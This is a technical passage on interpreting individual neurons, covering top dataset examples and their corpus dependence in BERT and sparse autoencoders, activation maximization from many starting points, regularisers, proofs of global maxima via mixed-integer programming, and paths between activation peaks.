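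A simple model accounts for the slow growth. Suppose that several cues each raise a neuron's activation by the same amount, and that each appears independently in one input out of a hundred. Three cues then occur together in one input out of a million, and five in one out of ten billion. Each further step in activation requires a hundred times as many inputs, so the strongest activation grows logarithmically with the number of inputs searched. An optimiser can put all the cues into one input, whether or not they ever occur together naturally.

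The variety of a sample matters as well as its size. When Xiao and Kreiman drew the same number of images from ten random categories instead of the full thousand, the highest activations they found in the later layers were clearly lower.

### How many examples to keep

A larger search finds higher activations and so estimates the maximum better, but the top examples become less representative of the dataset unless the list grows with it. Ten examples are the top 0.1 percent of 10,000 inputs, but only the top 0.0001 percent of 10 million.

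Lengthening the list may not help much. In the three-tent network, the top 75 inputs all came from one peak. Similarly, if a neuron responds strongly to buses and a little less to zebras, and one image in a thousand shows a bus, then about 3,000 bus images may rank above the first zebra in a dataset of 3 million. The extra examples are also often near-copies, since many web pages follow the same template.

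A short search has the opposite problem. In the sample that van der Ben and colleagues took from the Pile, a large mixed corpus of text, 258 of the Pythia features they tried were active on at least one sequence, but only 143 were active on ten or more. For the other 115, a list of the top ten examples includes every active sequence in the sample, strong or weak. Comparing the lowest activation on the list with the threshold shows when this has happened.

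One way to see a wider range of activating inputs is to keep a larger pool and sample from it. Van der Ben and colleagues drew ten sequences at random from each feature's top 100, repeated this five times, and found that the scores of the resulting descriptions varied considerably between draws. They say researchers should report the number of independent draws, along with the corpus, its size and the rule for choosing examples.

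### The same neuron in four corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest demonstration that top examples depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model, and searched four collections of sentences: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other sentences from Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. BERT puts a special token at the start of its input, and researchers often use the 768 numbers that its last layer computes for this token to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of these numbers as a neuron.

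The main example is neuron 221. Its top sentences from the Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported historical events, and those from the novels described characters taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have described the neuron confidently, but the other two lists would have contradicted that description.

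To find out how common this was, they asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. A pattern could be any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 numbers with random weights), and some contained randomly drawn sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

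| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Top examples thus showed far more patterns than random sentences did, but the patterns often changed with the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across the four corpora. That average is probably based on fairly few neurons, because their results divide the 25 among the corpora as 5, 8, 6 and 6, which suggests that each of the 25 is one neuron on one corpus rather than on all four.

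The result for random directions is arguably more informative. Their top sentences looked as meaningful as a neuron's, though nobody would expect an arbitrary mixture of 768 numbers to represent a concept. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction encodes that pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by geometry. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. The four corpora form separate clouds in this space, and a linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. Nearby points also tend to represent similar sentences. The sentences furthest along an axis may therefore be neighbours that share one topic in one corpus and a different topic in another, even if the axis measures neither.

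They tested the second half of this explanation by comparing the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. If the pattern comes from one neighbourhood, the two sets of distances should be similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average score was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference was significant overall (p = 0.0004) but not in either Wikipedia collection alone. Because both scores are also low, the evidence that neighbourhoods within a corpus matter is weaker than the evidence that the corpora are separated.

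Some neurons have a meaning that holds across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each group. Within a single corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. This happened in all four corpora for only 1.9 percent of pairs, which is still far above chance, but a reader could not tell these neurons from the rest by looking at their top ten sentences.

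Combining the corpora would have hidden the problem. For a given neuron, the top-ten lists of sentences from two corpora had overlapping activation ranges in only 38 percent of cases. In the other 62 percent, every sentence on one list activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence on the other, so a merged search would return sentences from only one corpus.

Some sentences also appeared repeatedly. The Quora top tens of the 768 neurons have 7,680 places, but only 4,551 different sentences filled them. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared for 56 neurons. The 1 percent of questions that lay furthest from all the others took 48 percent of the places. Removing these outliers did not remove the illusion, so they aren't its main cause. Still, when a sentence appears in the top tens of dozens of neurons, the reason probably has more to do with the sentence than with any one neuron.

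The figure of 2.5 patterns is not a reliable estimate for newer work. BERT is small by current standards, and the study covers only its last layer, apart from an informal look at layers 2 and 7. The neurons it examines are coordinates of an output vector, not hidden units in an MLP block. The nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each hidden unit separately, which could make those units more consistent than an arbitrary direction.

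With sparse autoencoders, however, the results of a search still depend on the corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues searched for the same randomly chosen features in four corpora, again with 10,000 sequences from each. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile, 236 were active on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, 223 on computer code and 215 on Wikipedia. Only 190 were active on all four. The results for Apertus-8B were similar, with 264 features active on at least one corpus and 189 on all four. Someone who searched only Wikipedia would have found no examples for 43 of the Pythia features and might have taken them for dead.

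Chance explains some of this. A feature that is active on one sequence in 10,000 has only a 63 percent probability of appearing in a sample of 10,000 sequences, even from a corpus that suits it. The rest presumably reflects real differences, since some features respond to things that encyclopedias rarely contain. A missing feature looks the same in both cases, but enlarging the sample from the same corpus can help tell them apart, because a larger sample can reveal the feature only if the corpus contains inputs that activate it.

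### Optimised text and the best dataset text

Text can't be changed in small steps, so Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used gradients to suggest replacements for single tokens, kept the best results and repeated the process in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. Their method rewards high activation and penalises cross-entropy, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model. Twelve-token passages from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they regard anything below 6 as reasonably ordinary.

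Researchers compared optimised 12-token prompts with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, for a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimised prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than anything in the dataset. Less fluent prompts reached an activation of 10.16. Some of the strongest prompts combined cues that writers use separately, as in "i.e. for example", which is consistent with a dataset search missing rare combinations. Others contained misspellings such as "exmaple", which a search would find only in a very large corpus.

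The gap did not appear in every comparison. Thompson and colleagues also chose 50 random directions in the model's internal activations at each of seven layers, and searched 100 million tokens for the text that best matched each direction. Optimised prompts matched better when any text was allowed, but the dataset examples were slightly ahead when the prompts were limited to a cross-entropy below 6. Searching natural text may therefore come close to the highest activation that fluent text can produce, with mainly gibberish exceeding it.

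A single optimised prompt is also an unreliable benchmark. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so an unlucky run could easily fall below a good dataset example. Graham and colleagues extended this kind of search to 205 sparse autoencoder features. They also describe how the search gets stuck when it replaces one token at a time, and they added a language model that proposes larger changes. Tigges and colleagues later showed that, for some neurons, fluent text written to match a description can produce a clearly higher activation than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

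The gap is much larger if the input need not be text. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) continuously varied the numbers that represent a word to maximise a neuron's activation. Across 924 BERT neurons, the optimised inputs had an average activation of 42.5, while the best single word in the vocabulary for each neuron averaged 1.28. The optimised vectors were only about 1.3 times as long as those of words, so their length doesn't account for the difference. But they did not resemble words. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, compared with 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit".

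Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words use only about 3 percent of a neuron's potential, so describing neurons by words is unfaithful. Another reading is that the unused 97 percent has no bearing on what the neuron does with language, because BERT never receives the vectors needed to reach it in use. The disagreement is about which inputs to consider. The word that activates a neuron most is by definition the maximum over single words, but it is far from the maximum over all vectors.

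Even optimised inputs made of real tokens are unusual. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) finds that optimised prompts that lead to much the same outputs as natural ones consist largely of tokens rare in the corpus. Simple classifiers could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the model's internal activations. A neuron's response to such an optimised prompt may therefore arise differently from its response to ordinary text.

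### The case for dataset examples

Someone who wants to know what a neuron does in use has good reason to accept the lower maximum found by searching a dataset, because dataset examples really occur and the dataset shows roughly how often similar inputs do. The "exmaple" prompt shows something about how the neuron works, but readers of a description mostly need to know how it responds to the correctly spelled word.

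Ranking also takes less computation than optimisation when there are many neurons. As Thompson and colleagues point out, one pass over the corpus covers every neuron, whereas optimisation starts afresh for each. One run of their method took about 200 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, running it once for each of the roughly 32,000 features in one layer of the autoencoders that Ronge and colleagues used would take about 74 days, and several starts per feature would multiply that time. For a handful of neurons, optimisation takes less computation.

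The pass over the dataset records every activation, not just the highest, so the researcher can draw inputs from any level, including the middle of the range and the inputs that barely activate the neuron. Looking at these inputs can change the description. Below an activation of about 5, for instance, the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B responds to many prompts that have nothing to do with examples.

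## Optimising an input from many starting points

Gradient ascent can find inputs that no dataset contains, but each run returns only one result, which depends on its starting point. Researchers therefore repeat the search from several starting points and compare the results. If all the runs agree, the neuron may have a single peak, but how well the agreement supports that conclusion depends on how many starting points they used, how they sampled them, and which function the search was actually maximising.

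### The procedure step by step

Published methods differ in detail, but most of them do the following:

1. Choose the number to raise. For a hidden channel this is the sum or mean of its map. For an output unit of a classifier it is usually the score before softmax, the final operation that turns scores into probabilities. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* explains, a class's probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall.
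2. Choose a starting input, such as an image of random pixel values.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation, minus a penalty if there is one, and move the input a small step in that direction.
4. Restore any constraint that the step has broken, for instance by rescaling the input to a fixed norm.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activation has almost stopped rising, or for a fixed number of steps.
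6. Start again from a new input. At the end, keep the result with the highest activation, or all the results that differ.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* uses 1,000 steps for every neuron, a simple rule that may stop a run before it reaches a peak. Two runs stopped early can produce different images even though both were heading for the same peak. Running them longer would reveal this. Measuring the gradient could show that they were unfinished, because the gradient is close to zero at a smooth peak inside the input domain.

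The last step also needs a rule for deciding when two results are the same. Comparing pixels is too strict for a convolutional channel, because moving a pattern slightly changes almost every pixel but hardly affects the channel's mean activation. Many researchers judge by eye whether two results match.

### How a regulariser changes the peaks

A search with a penalty climbs f(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and this function can have different peaks from f(x). The three-tent neuron, whose peaks A, B and C are at x = 2, 6 and 9, illustrates this. The table uses the penalty R(x) = x², the one-variable version of the penalty on large pixel values in *SALVE*. It gives each peak's height after subtracting the penalty, and the share of random starts that reach it with very small steps.

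| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (40%) | 4 (30%) | 10 (5%) |
| 0.1 | 2.6 (45%) | 0.4 (42.5%) | 1.9 (12.5%) |
| 0.3 | 1.8 (87.5%) | no peak | −14.3 (12.5%) |

With λ = 0.1, the neuron's lowest peak becomes the global maximum of the penalised function. With λ = 0.3, B is no longer a peak, because the penalty falls more steeply towards zero than the left side of the tent rises. The penalty also gives the flat regions a slope, so searches that would have stayed put now move left into a tent. This makes C easier to find, although it is no longer the highest point.

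Random transformations also change the function being maximised. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent and rotates it by up to 5 degrees before each step. On average, the search then follows the gradient of the mean activation over all these versions of the image, and averaging lowers narrow peaks more than wide ones. If each step on the three-tent neuron first shifts x at random by up to 1 in either direction, the mean activation is 2.25 at the top of A, 2.67 at B and 1.25 at C, so the global maximum moves to B. Researchers may want this change, since an activation that vanishes when the image shifts by one pixel is weak evidence of how the neuron responds to photographs.

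*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its crests lie). The paper's method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases. This leaves f(x) unchanged but shrinks the input domain. A peak in the smaller domain may not be a peak in the full one, because changing the magnitudes might raise the activation further. Taken literally, the constraint also excludes almost every real photograph, because hardly any has exactly the average magnitudes.

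Fel and colleagues introduced the constraint because, in their experience, the method of *Feature Visualization* fails on newer image networks no matter how many transformations it uses. They found that the images it produced for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency content than photographs do. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* later applied a similar method to a vision transformer and obtained rather abstract, diffuse images.

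Some properties of a published image come from the regulariser. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) visualises sparse autoencoder features with two penalties, one of which is intended to produce dark backgrounds. A dark background in these images is therefore not evidence that the feature responds to darkness.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* raises a broader problem with maximising f(x) − R(x). If we treat the penalty R(x) as a measure of how unlikely an image is, this method finds the most probable image under a distribution that favours high activation. In many dimensions, the most probable point can be quite unlike a typical one. With 784 independent standard normal variables, for example, the most probable point is zero in every variable, but nearly all samples lie about 28 units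 away from it. The paper therefore proposes drawing many samples from such a distribution instead of searching for its peak.

### Nine starts and one pattern

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues fixed the input's norm but used no penalty, and tested whether the result depended on the starting point. They trained a deep belief network and a stacked denoising autoencoder without labels on two datasets, one of 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and one of 100,000 patches of natural images (12 × 12 pixels). They optimised inputs for units in the second and third layers from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest activation.

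Most starts produced roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. Erhan and colleagues concluded that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units, at least in these networks, tended to have one peak. They state the finding more strongly in their introduction than in their results, referring to all the starts they tested instead of most.

Suppose that all nine starts for a unit do agree. If basins other than the one found attract a share q of starts, the probability that nine independent starts all miss them is (1 − q)⁹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

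q = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28

so agreement rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only that the other basins together attract more than about 28 percent of starts. Nine starts would miss a basin with a 5 percent share, such as that of peak C, 63 percent of the time. This is why finding C reliably took 59 starts. If eight of the nine agree and one does not, the limit for the other basins rises to about 43 percent. In neither case do the runs give any information about how high the peaks in the other basins are.

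Agreement across many units is much stronger evidence about units in general. If 36 units each had nine agreeing starts, that would make 324 starts without an exception, and the average share of the other basins could be at most about 0.9 percent. This holds even if the share varies between units, because for a given average, complete agreement is most likely when all the shares are equal. A single unit could still have a rival basin of 20 percent, and every unit could still have tiny basins, however high their peaks. Erhan and colleagues showed the variation between starts for only four examples from each dataset, so their published images support a much weaker limit.

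The starts were also less varied than "random" suggests. Erhan and colleagues drew every pixel uniformly between 0 and 1. Such a value has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, so the cosine of the angle between a noise image and a plain grey one is close to

(1/2) / √(1/3) ≈ 0.87

which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees. Nearly all the starts on the digit networks therefore lay about 30 degrees from the same grey image. The region within 31 degrees of it takes up less than one part in 10²⁰⁰ of the sphere that the search moved on. The 28 percent is thus a share of starts near grey, and says little about how much of the sphere leads to other peaks.

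Erhan and colleagues found that the search no longer converged to a single result when they enlarged the natural image patches to 20 × 20 pixels. The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, since the digit images had almost twice as many. The researchers suspected that larger natural patches were more complicated data.

A second experiment supported the same conclusion. One unit of the deep belief network was held fully on while the network generated matching images. For a given unit, the small natural patches looked much alike, the digits fell into one or two kinds, and the larger patches fell into many. On digits, gradient ascent may therefore have shown only one pattern for some units that are associated with two. However, the generated images reflect everything the network has learned about digits, not just what activates one unit.

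### Starting from clusters of real images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, chose starts that were meant to lead to different results. They studied a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers and 1,000 output classes. For an output unit such as "bell pepper", their method works as follows:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in the layer before the output.
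2. Reduce these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then to two with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar images close together.
3. Divide the resulting map into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
4. Average the 15 images nearest to each centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Run activation maximization from each of the ten blurred averages.

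For a hidden unit, the method starts from the 1,000 images that activate it most among 50,000 validation images.

The resulting images differed clearly. Those for the bell pepper unit showed a single red pepper, groups of peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for a cinema unit showed rows of seats and the outside of the building at night. Images for the same unit did not vary noticeably in the first two layers, but they varied more and more from the third layer on.

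Getting different images from different starting points doesn't prove that the unit's activation has different peaks. The method always returns ten images because Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten, and an image may resemble its starting point just because the search hasn't moved far. In a test that bears on this, they took two photographs from different clusters, made eight blends between them, and started a search from each. For the ostrich unit, the results showed either large heads against blue sky or distant birds on grass, and no mixture of the two. We would expect such a switch where the line between the photographs crosses from one peak's basin into another's.

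Different starting images did not always lead to different kinds of result. Searches that began from stuffed or sliced peppers ended with whole ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that whole peppers might have a larger basin of attraction, or that the network never learned to associate stuffing with the pepper class.

In the sixth and seventh layers, searches from very different starting images often ended at similar images. One unit in the sixth layer responded strongly to turtles, divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, but the search ended with something like a turtle in goggles whether it started from averaged faces or averaged vehicles. A heatmap method suggested that the unit responded to round, goggle-like shapes in several of these photographs. A neuron's top examples can therefore vary widely even when every search ends at much the same image.

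These findings can be reconciled with the 2009 result, in which searches from noise agreed. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) still describes searches from noise as mostly converging to similar-looking images, even on larger networks. If noise lies almost entirely in one basin, searches from more noise starts will keep reaching the same peak, while searches from averaged photographs can start in other basins. A researcher checking for other peaks should use both kinds of start, because searches from photographs alone can miss a peak that, like C, lies far from any data.

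### Pushing the results apart

*Feature Visualization* obtains variety without choosing special starts. It optimises several images at once and adds a term that lowers the score when they resemble each other. For each image a, it computes a table G_a, called a Gram matrix, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions. The diversity term is the negative sum of the similarities between these tables:

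C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two tables, each written out as one long vector. Because the tables add up over all positions, moving an object across the image barely changes them. The images must instead differ in texture and in which patterns occur together.

For one unit, ordinary optimisation produced an image like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Optimising for diversity produced some images without eyes and one with edges curving the other way, which suggested that the unit responds to fur in general. Photographs that activated the unit, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture, broadly confirmed this. According to the article, optimising for diversity can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes, and can divide a neuron's inputs in unnatural ways.

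The images need not lie on separate peaks. Consider a neuron with a single peak, f(x) = 1 − x², and optimise two inputs a and b together, with a bonus of 0.4 for each unit of distance between them:

f(a) + f(b) + 0.4 |a − b|

The best pair is a = 0.2 and b = −0.2. Both have an activation of 0.96, almost the maximum, but neither is a peak, and without the diversity term both would move to zero. In general, the gradient of the activation at the optimum cancels the gradient of the diversity term, so it is zero only where the diversity term's gradient is also zero. If the neuron has a long, level ridge, a diversity term will spread the images along it while barely reducing their activation.

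Switching off the diversity term and continuing the search would help to tell these cases apart. Images that merge came from one peak, while images that stay put and remain different may lie on separate peaks. Images on a nearly level ridge would also stay apart, but without a drop in activation between them, so the researcher has to measure the activation between the images. Slow convergence complicates the test, since the searches in *Feature Visualization* were still gaining activation after thousands of steps. The paper's images show that one unit can respond strongly to varied inputs, but they do not establish how many peaks there are.

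The method of Nguyen and colleagues provides better evidence of separate peaks, because every run maximises the same function and only the starting points differ. But a varied set of images from one ridge may be just as useful for finding out what else activates a neuron.

### Whether the network treats optimised inputs like photographs

A search may find a real activation peak that photographs never reach. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed checking whether an optimised image for the "cat" output unit produces activations in the earlier layers similar to those from photographs of cats. It should if the image shows what the network uses to recognise cats.

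They applied the check to Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. In every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for photographs paired with optimised images of their class. They then rescaled the results:

score = (r_optimised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

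A score of 1 means an optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are.

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference is expected in the first few layers, because they respond to colours and edges, which are unnatural in optimised images. But the low scores continued into layers that, according to *Feature Visualization*, respond to more complex patterns and parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the optimised images do not explain how the network processes photographs. They also point out that the higher scores near the output don't show that the activations arose in the same way.

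This conclusion is broader than the evidence, which covers one network, one visualization method and ten randomly chosen classes with ten optimised images each. Geirhos and colleagues compared only a sample of the possible pairs, because they estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years. They used units in the last layer because these have a known meaning, so we can't tell from this experiment whether optimised images for hidden units would give the same result. The result was much the same with two other measures of similarity.

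*Feature Accentuation* repeats a version of the check with a different kind of optimised image. It starts each search from a photograph x₀ and maximises

f(x) − λ ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) stands for the activations in an early hidden layer. The penalty thus keeps the image close to the photograph as the network represents it, not pixel by pixel. Conventional visualizations again scored poorly. The new images matched photographs of their class well, and on average even better than those photographs matched each other. With λ = 0 the advantage disappeared.

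This is a partial answer. The penalty directly rewards similar activations in one layer, so some improvement in the check is expected. But the check covers all layers, and it compares the image with other photographs of the class as well as the one it started from. The penalty also stops the search short of a peak, so the images no longer maximise the neuron's activation, and the search can add things that were never in the photograph. When *Feature Accentuation* raised the "school bus" output on a picture of an iguana, bus-like details appeared, although the iguana had originally lowered that output.

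*LINE* (2026) searches without gradients. A language model proposes concepts, an image generator draws them, and the neuron's activation on the images guides the next proposals. The images are easier to interpret than those from one gradient-based method but often produce lower activations, a difference *LINE* attributes to uninterpretable artefacts that gradients exploit. The search still depends on its starting point, a list of ImageNet class names. For a neuron that seemed to respond to graduation clothes, none of the names was close enough to lead the search to that concept.

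### Proving that a maximum is global

No number of restarts can prove that a higher peak doesn't exist, but other methods sometimes can. If there are few enough possible inputs, one can try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 one-token inputs and 2.5 billion two-token inputs, which are few enough to try, but it has 125 trillion three-token inputs. Similarly, there are only 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels, but about 10²³⁶ of 28 × 28 pixels.

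For continuous inputs, we can use a limit on the neuron's slope to bound its global maximum instead of trying every input. The three-tent neuron's positive weights add up to about 88 and its negative weights to about −88, so its slope always stays between −88 and 88. If we evaluate the neuron at 1,001 points spaced 0.01 apart, every input is within 0.005 of one of them. The highest value at these points is 10, so the global maximum is at most 10 + 88 × 0.005 = 10.44. Like exhaustive search, this method becomes impractical when the neuron has more than a few inputs.

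For ReLU networks, a better method is to maximise the neuron over each linear piece separately. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear, and maximising a linear function within flat boundaries is easy. The three-tent neuron has nine linear pieces between 0 and 10. Its highest point must be at the end of a piece, so evaluating the ten endpoints proves that C is the global maximum.

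In larger networks the number of on-off patterns is far too large to list, but a solver can avoid examining most of them. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, describe each ReLU with input w · y + b by the equation

w · y + b = x − s

with x and s both at least zero. A variable z, which can only be 0 or 1, forces one of the two to be zero, so that x is exactly the ReLU's output. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) uses the same description and notes that it reproduces the network exactly, with one such variable for each hidden unit. The solver fixes some of these variables and computes an upper limit on the activation that the remaining choices allow. If the limit is below an activation it has already found, it discards all those patterns at once. When nothing remains, the best input found is the global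 maximum.

Fischetti and Jo used a solver to maximise each unit in a digit classifier with three hidden layers of eight units, over all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The solver found each unit's proven maximum within a second. They had first computed the range of values each unit could take, layer by layer, which made the solver more than ten times faster. A preliminary gradient method often failed to find any input with an activation above zero, presumably because a ReLU that is off has zero gradient.

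The proven maxima showed no recognisable pattern. An unrecognisable image from gradient ascent therefore does not always mean the search stopped at a poor local maximum. The true maximum can also be unrecognisable, at least when the only constraint on the image is the range of its pixel values.

The method quickly becomes slow as networks grow. On a related problem, finding the smallest change to an image that makes the network misread a digit, the solver finished within five minutes in only 67 percent of cases for a network with 70 hidden units. Networks with 104 and 186 hidden units took an hour or more. These tests ran on an ordinary laptop in 2017, and better solvers and computers will now handle larger networks. But a large language model has hundreds of thousands of hidden units, as well as operations, such as attention, that are not made of linear pieces.

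No exact method is likely to be fast on every ReLU network. As *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) notes, maximising the output of a trained one is NP-hard in general. A small construction shows why. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values for d variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and take

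f(x) = Σᵢ 2|xᵢ − ½| − Σ_c ReLU(u_c − 2)

For each condition c, u_c is the sum of 1 − x over the plain variables and x over the variables after a "not". The first sum reaches its maximum, d, only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. For such inputs, u_c is 3 if the condition fails and at most 2 if it holds, so each failed condition lowers f by 1. The global maximum of f is therefore d if some choice satisfies every condition, and less than d otherwise. A method that always found this maximum efficiently could also solve 3-SAT efficiently, and 3-SAT is NP-hard.

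This concerns the worst case, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce a network that encodes a hard logical puzzle. The small digit classifier was easy to solve. For a network of intermediate size, a solver that runs out of time is still useful because it reports the best activation it has found and an upper limit on all others. If the limit is 10 percent above that activation, no undiscovered peak can be more than 10 percent higher than the best one found, which restarts alone cannot show.

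## Mapping the peaks and the ground between them

Two inputs that both activate a neuron strongly may lie on one ridge or on separate peaks. To find out, a researcher can move from one input to the other in small steps and record the lowest activation along the way. If both inputs produce an activation of 10 and it never falls below 9.5 along the path, they lie on one ridge at that level. If it falls to 2, the path crosses a valley, but a different path might go around it.

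A single path along which activation stays high shows that two peaks are connected, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are separate, however many paths are tried. How separate they are depends on the height of the pass between them, which is the highest value that the lowest activation along a path can have. Every path tried gives a lower bound on this height. If the input domain is in one piece, any two peaks are connected at some activation level, so calling them separate means only that the pass is well below both.

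### Following a path between two inputs

A straight line, along which one input gradually fades into the other, is the obvious path between two inputs, but it can be a poor choice for images. Suppose two pictures show the same dog, on the left in one and on the right in the other. A convolutional channel, averaged over its map, responds about equally to both. The image halfway along the line shows two faint dogs and may activate the channel much less, whereas sliding the dog across the picture would keep the activation almost constant.

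A function of two inputs shows how large the error can be:

f(x, y) = 10 − 10(x² + y² − 1)² − 2y²

Its graph looks like a volcano with two peaks on the rim, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with an activation of 10. The straight line between the peaks passes through the centre of the crater, where the activation is 0. A path around the rim can stay at 8.1 or above, with its lowest point at a pass near (0, 0.95).

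*Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) uses a procedure that can find such detours. It takes the worst point on the straight line and improves it by gradient steps at right angles to the line. It then joins the improved point to both ends with new straight lines, and repeats the process on each half if necessary. On the volcano, the worst point is the centre of the crater, where the gradient is zero, so the search needs a small nudge before it can climb to the pass. The lowest activation on the new two-part path is about 6.7, and further repairs bring it closer to 8.1.

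Vrabel and colleagues applied this to GoogLeNet's classification loss, which is low when the network assigns a high probability to the correct class. They started with pairs of photographs whose loss was about 0.0001 or less. One repair typically kept the loss below 0.001 along the whole path. Small bumps remained, but they ignored any below that limit. The repaired point looked almost the same as the original blend, since the added pattern was only 1 to 5 percent as strong as the brightest pixel. They conclude that images with similar predictions are generally connected.

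They demonstrated the repair on individual examples. On 5,000 pairs, they measured only the straight line, where the highest loss had a median of 1.79, equivalent to a class probability of about 17 percent. Much of this loss came from the photographs themselves rather than from a valley between them. The worse photograph of each pair already had an average loss of 1.27, and the straight line added 1.00 on average.

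*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) reports even wider connections. Its method moves an image towards a photograph of another class in a way meant to keep the network's confidence in the original class unchanged. The resulting images look like the other class to a person, but the network's confidence in the original class stays high along the straight line back to the starting image.

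These findings do not rule out isolated peaks, because confidence can stay nearly constant while activation changes a lot. Suppose that the other 999 class scores are all 0. The score for the correct class can then fall from 30 to 14 while the loss stays below 0.001, so two sharp peaks in the score can look like one plateau in the loss. Learning about a neuron requires recording its own activation along the path. The results show that a search for paths should include images that would not occur naturally, because a faint pattern can be enough to bridge a valley.

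Tokens are discrete, so there is no straight line between two prompts, but a researcher can turn one into the other by replacing one token at a time. If two 12-token prompts differ at every position, there are about 479 million orders in which to replace the tokens. These orders pass through only 4,096 different mixtures, including the two original prompts, so a computer can measure the neuron's activation on every mixture and find exactly which order keeps it highest. A path that also uses other tokens might keep the activation higher still.

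### Watching level sets split

A level set contains all the inputs that give a neuron the same activation, like a contour line on a map. Instead of starting with two inputs and looking for a path, one can lower the level from the top and watch how the contours change. On the volcano, they do so as follows:

| Level | Region above the level | Level set |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 to 10 | two patches, one around each peak | two loops side by side |
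| 0 to 8.1 | one ring | two loops, one inside the other |
| below 0 | one disc | one loop |

The two patches merge at 8.1, the height of the pass. This follows a result from Morse theory, a branch of mathematics: the number and arrangement of a smooth function's patches can change only at the height of a peak, a pass or the bottom of a pit. If a contour changes form between two levels, one of these must lie at a height between them.

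The number of loops alone does not always show whether peaks are connected. The volcano has two loops at both level 9 and level 5, but at level 9 they surround separate peaks, and at level 5 they are the outer and inner edges of one connected ring. Determining whether peaks are connected requires examining the region above the level as well as its boundary.

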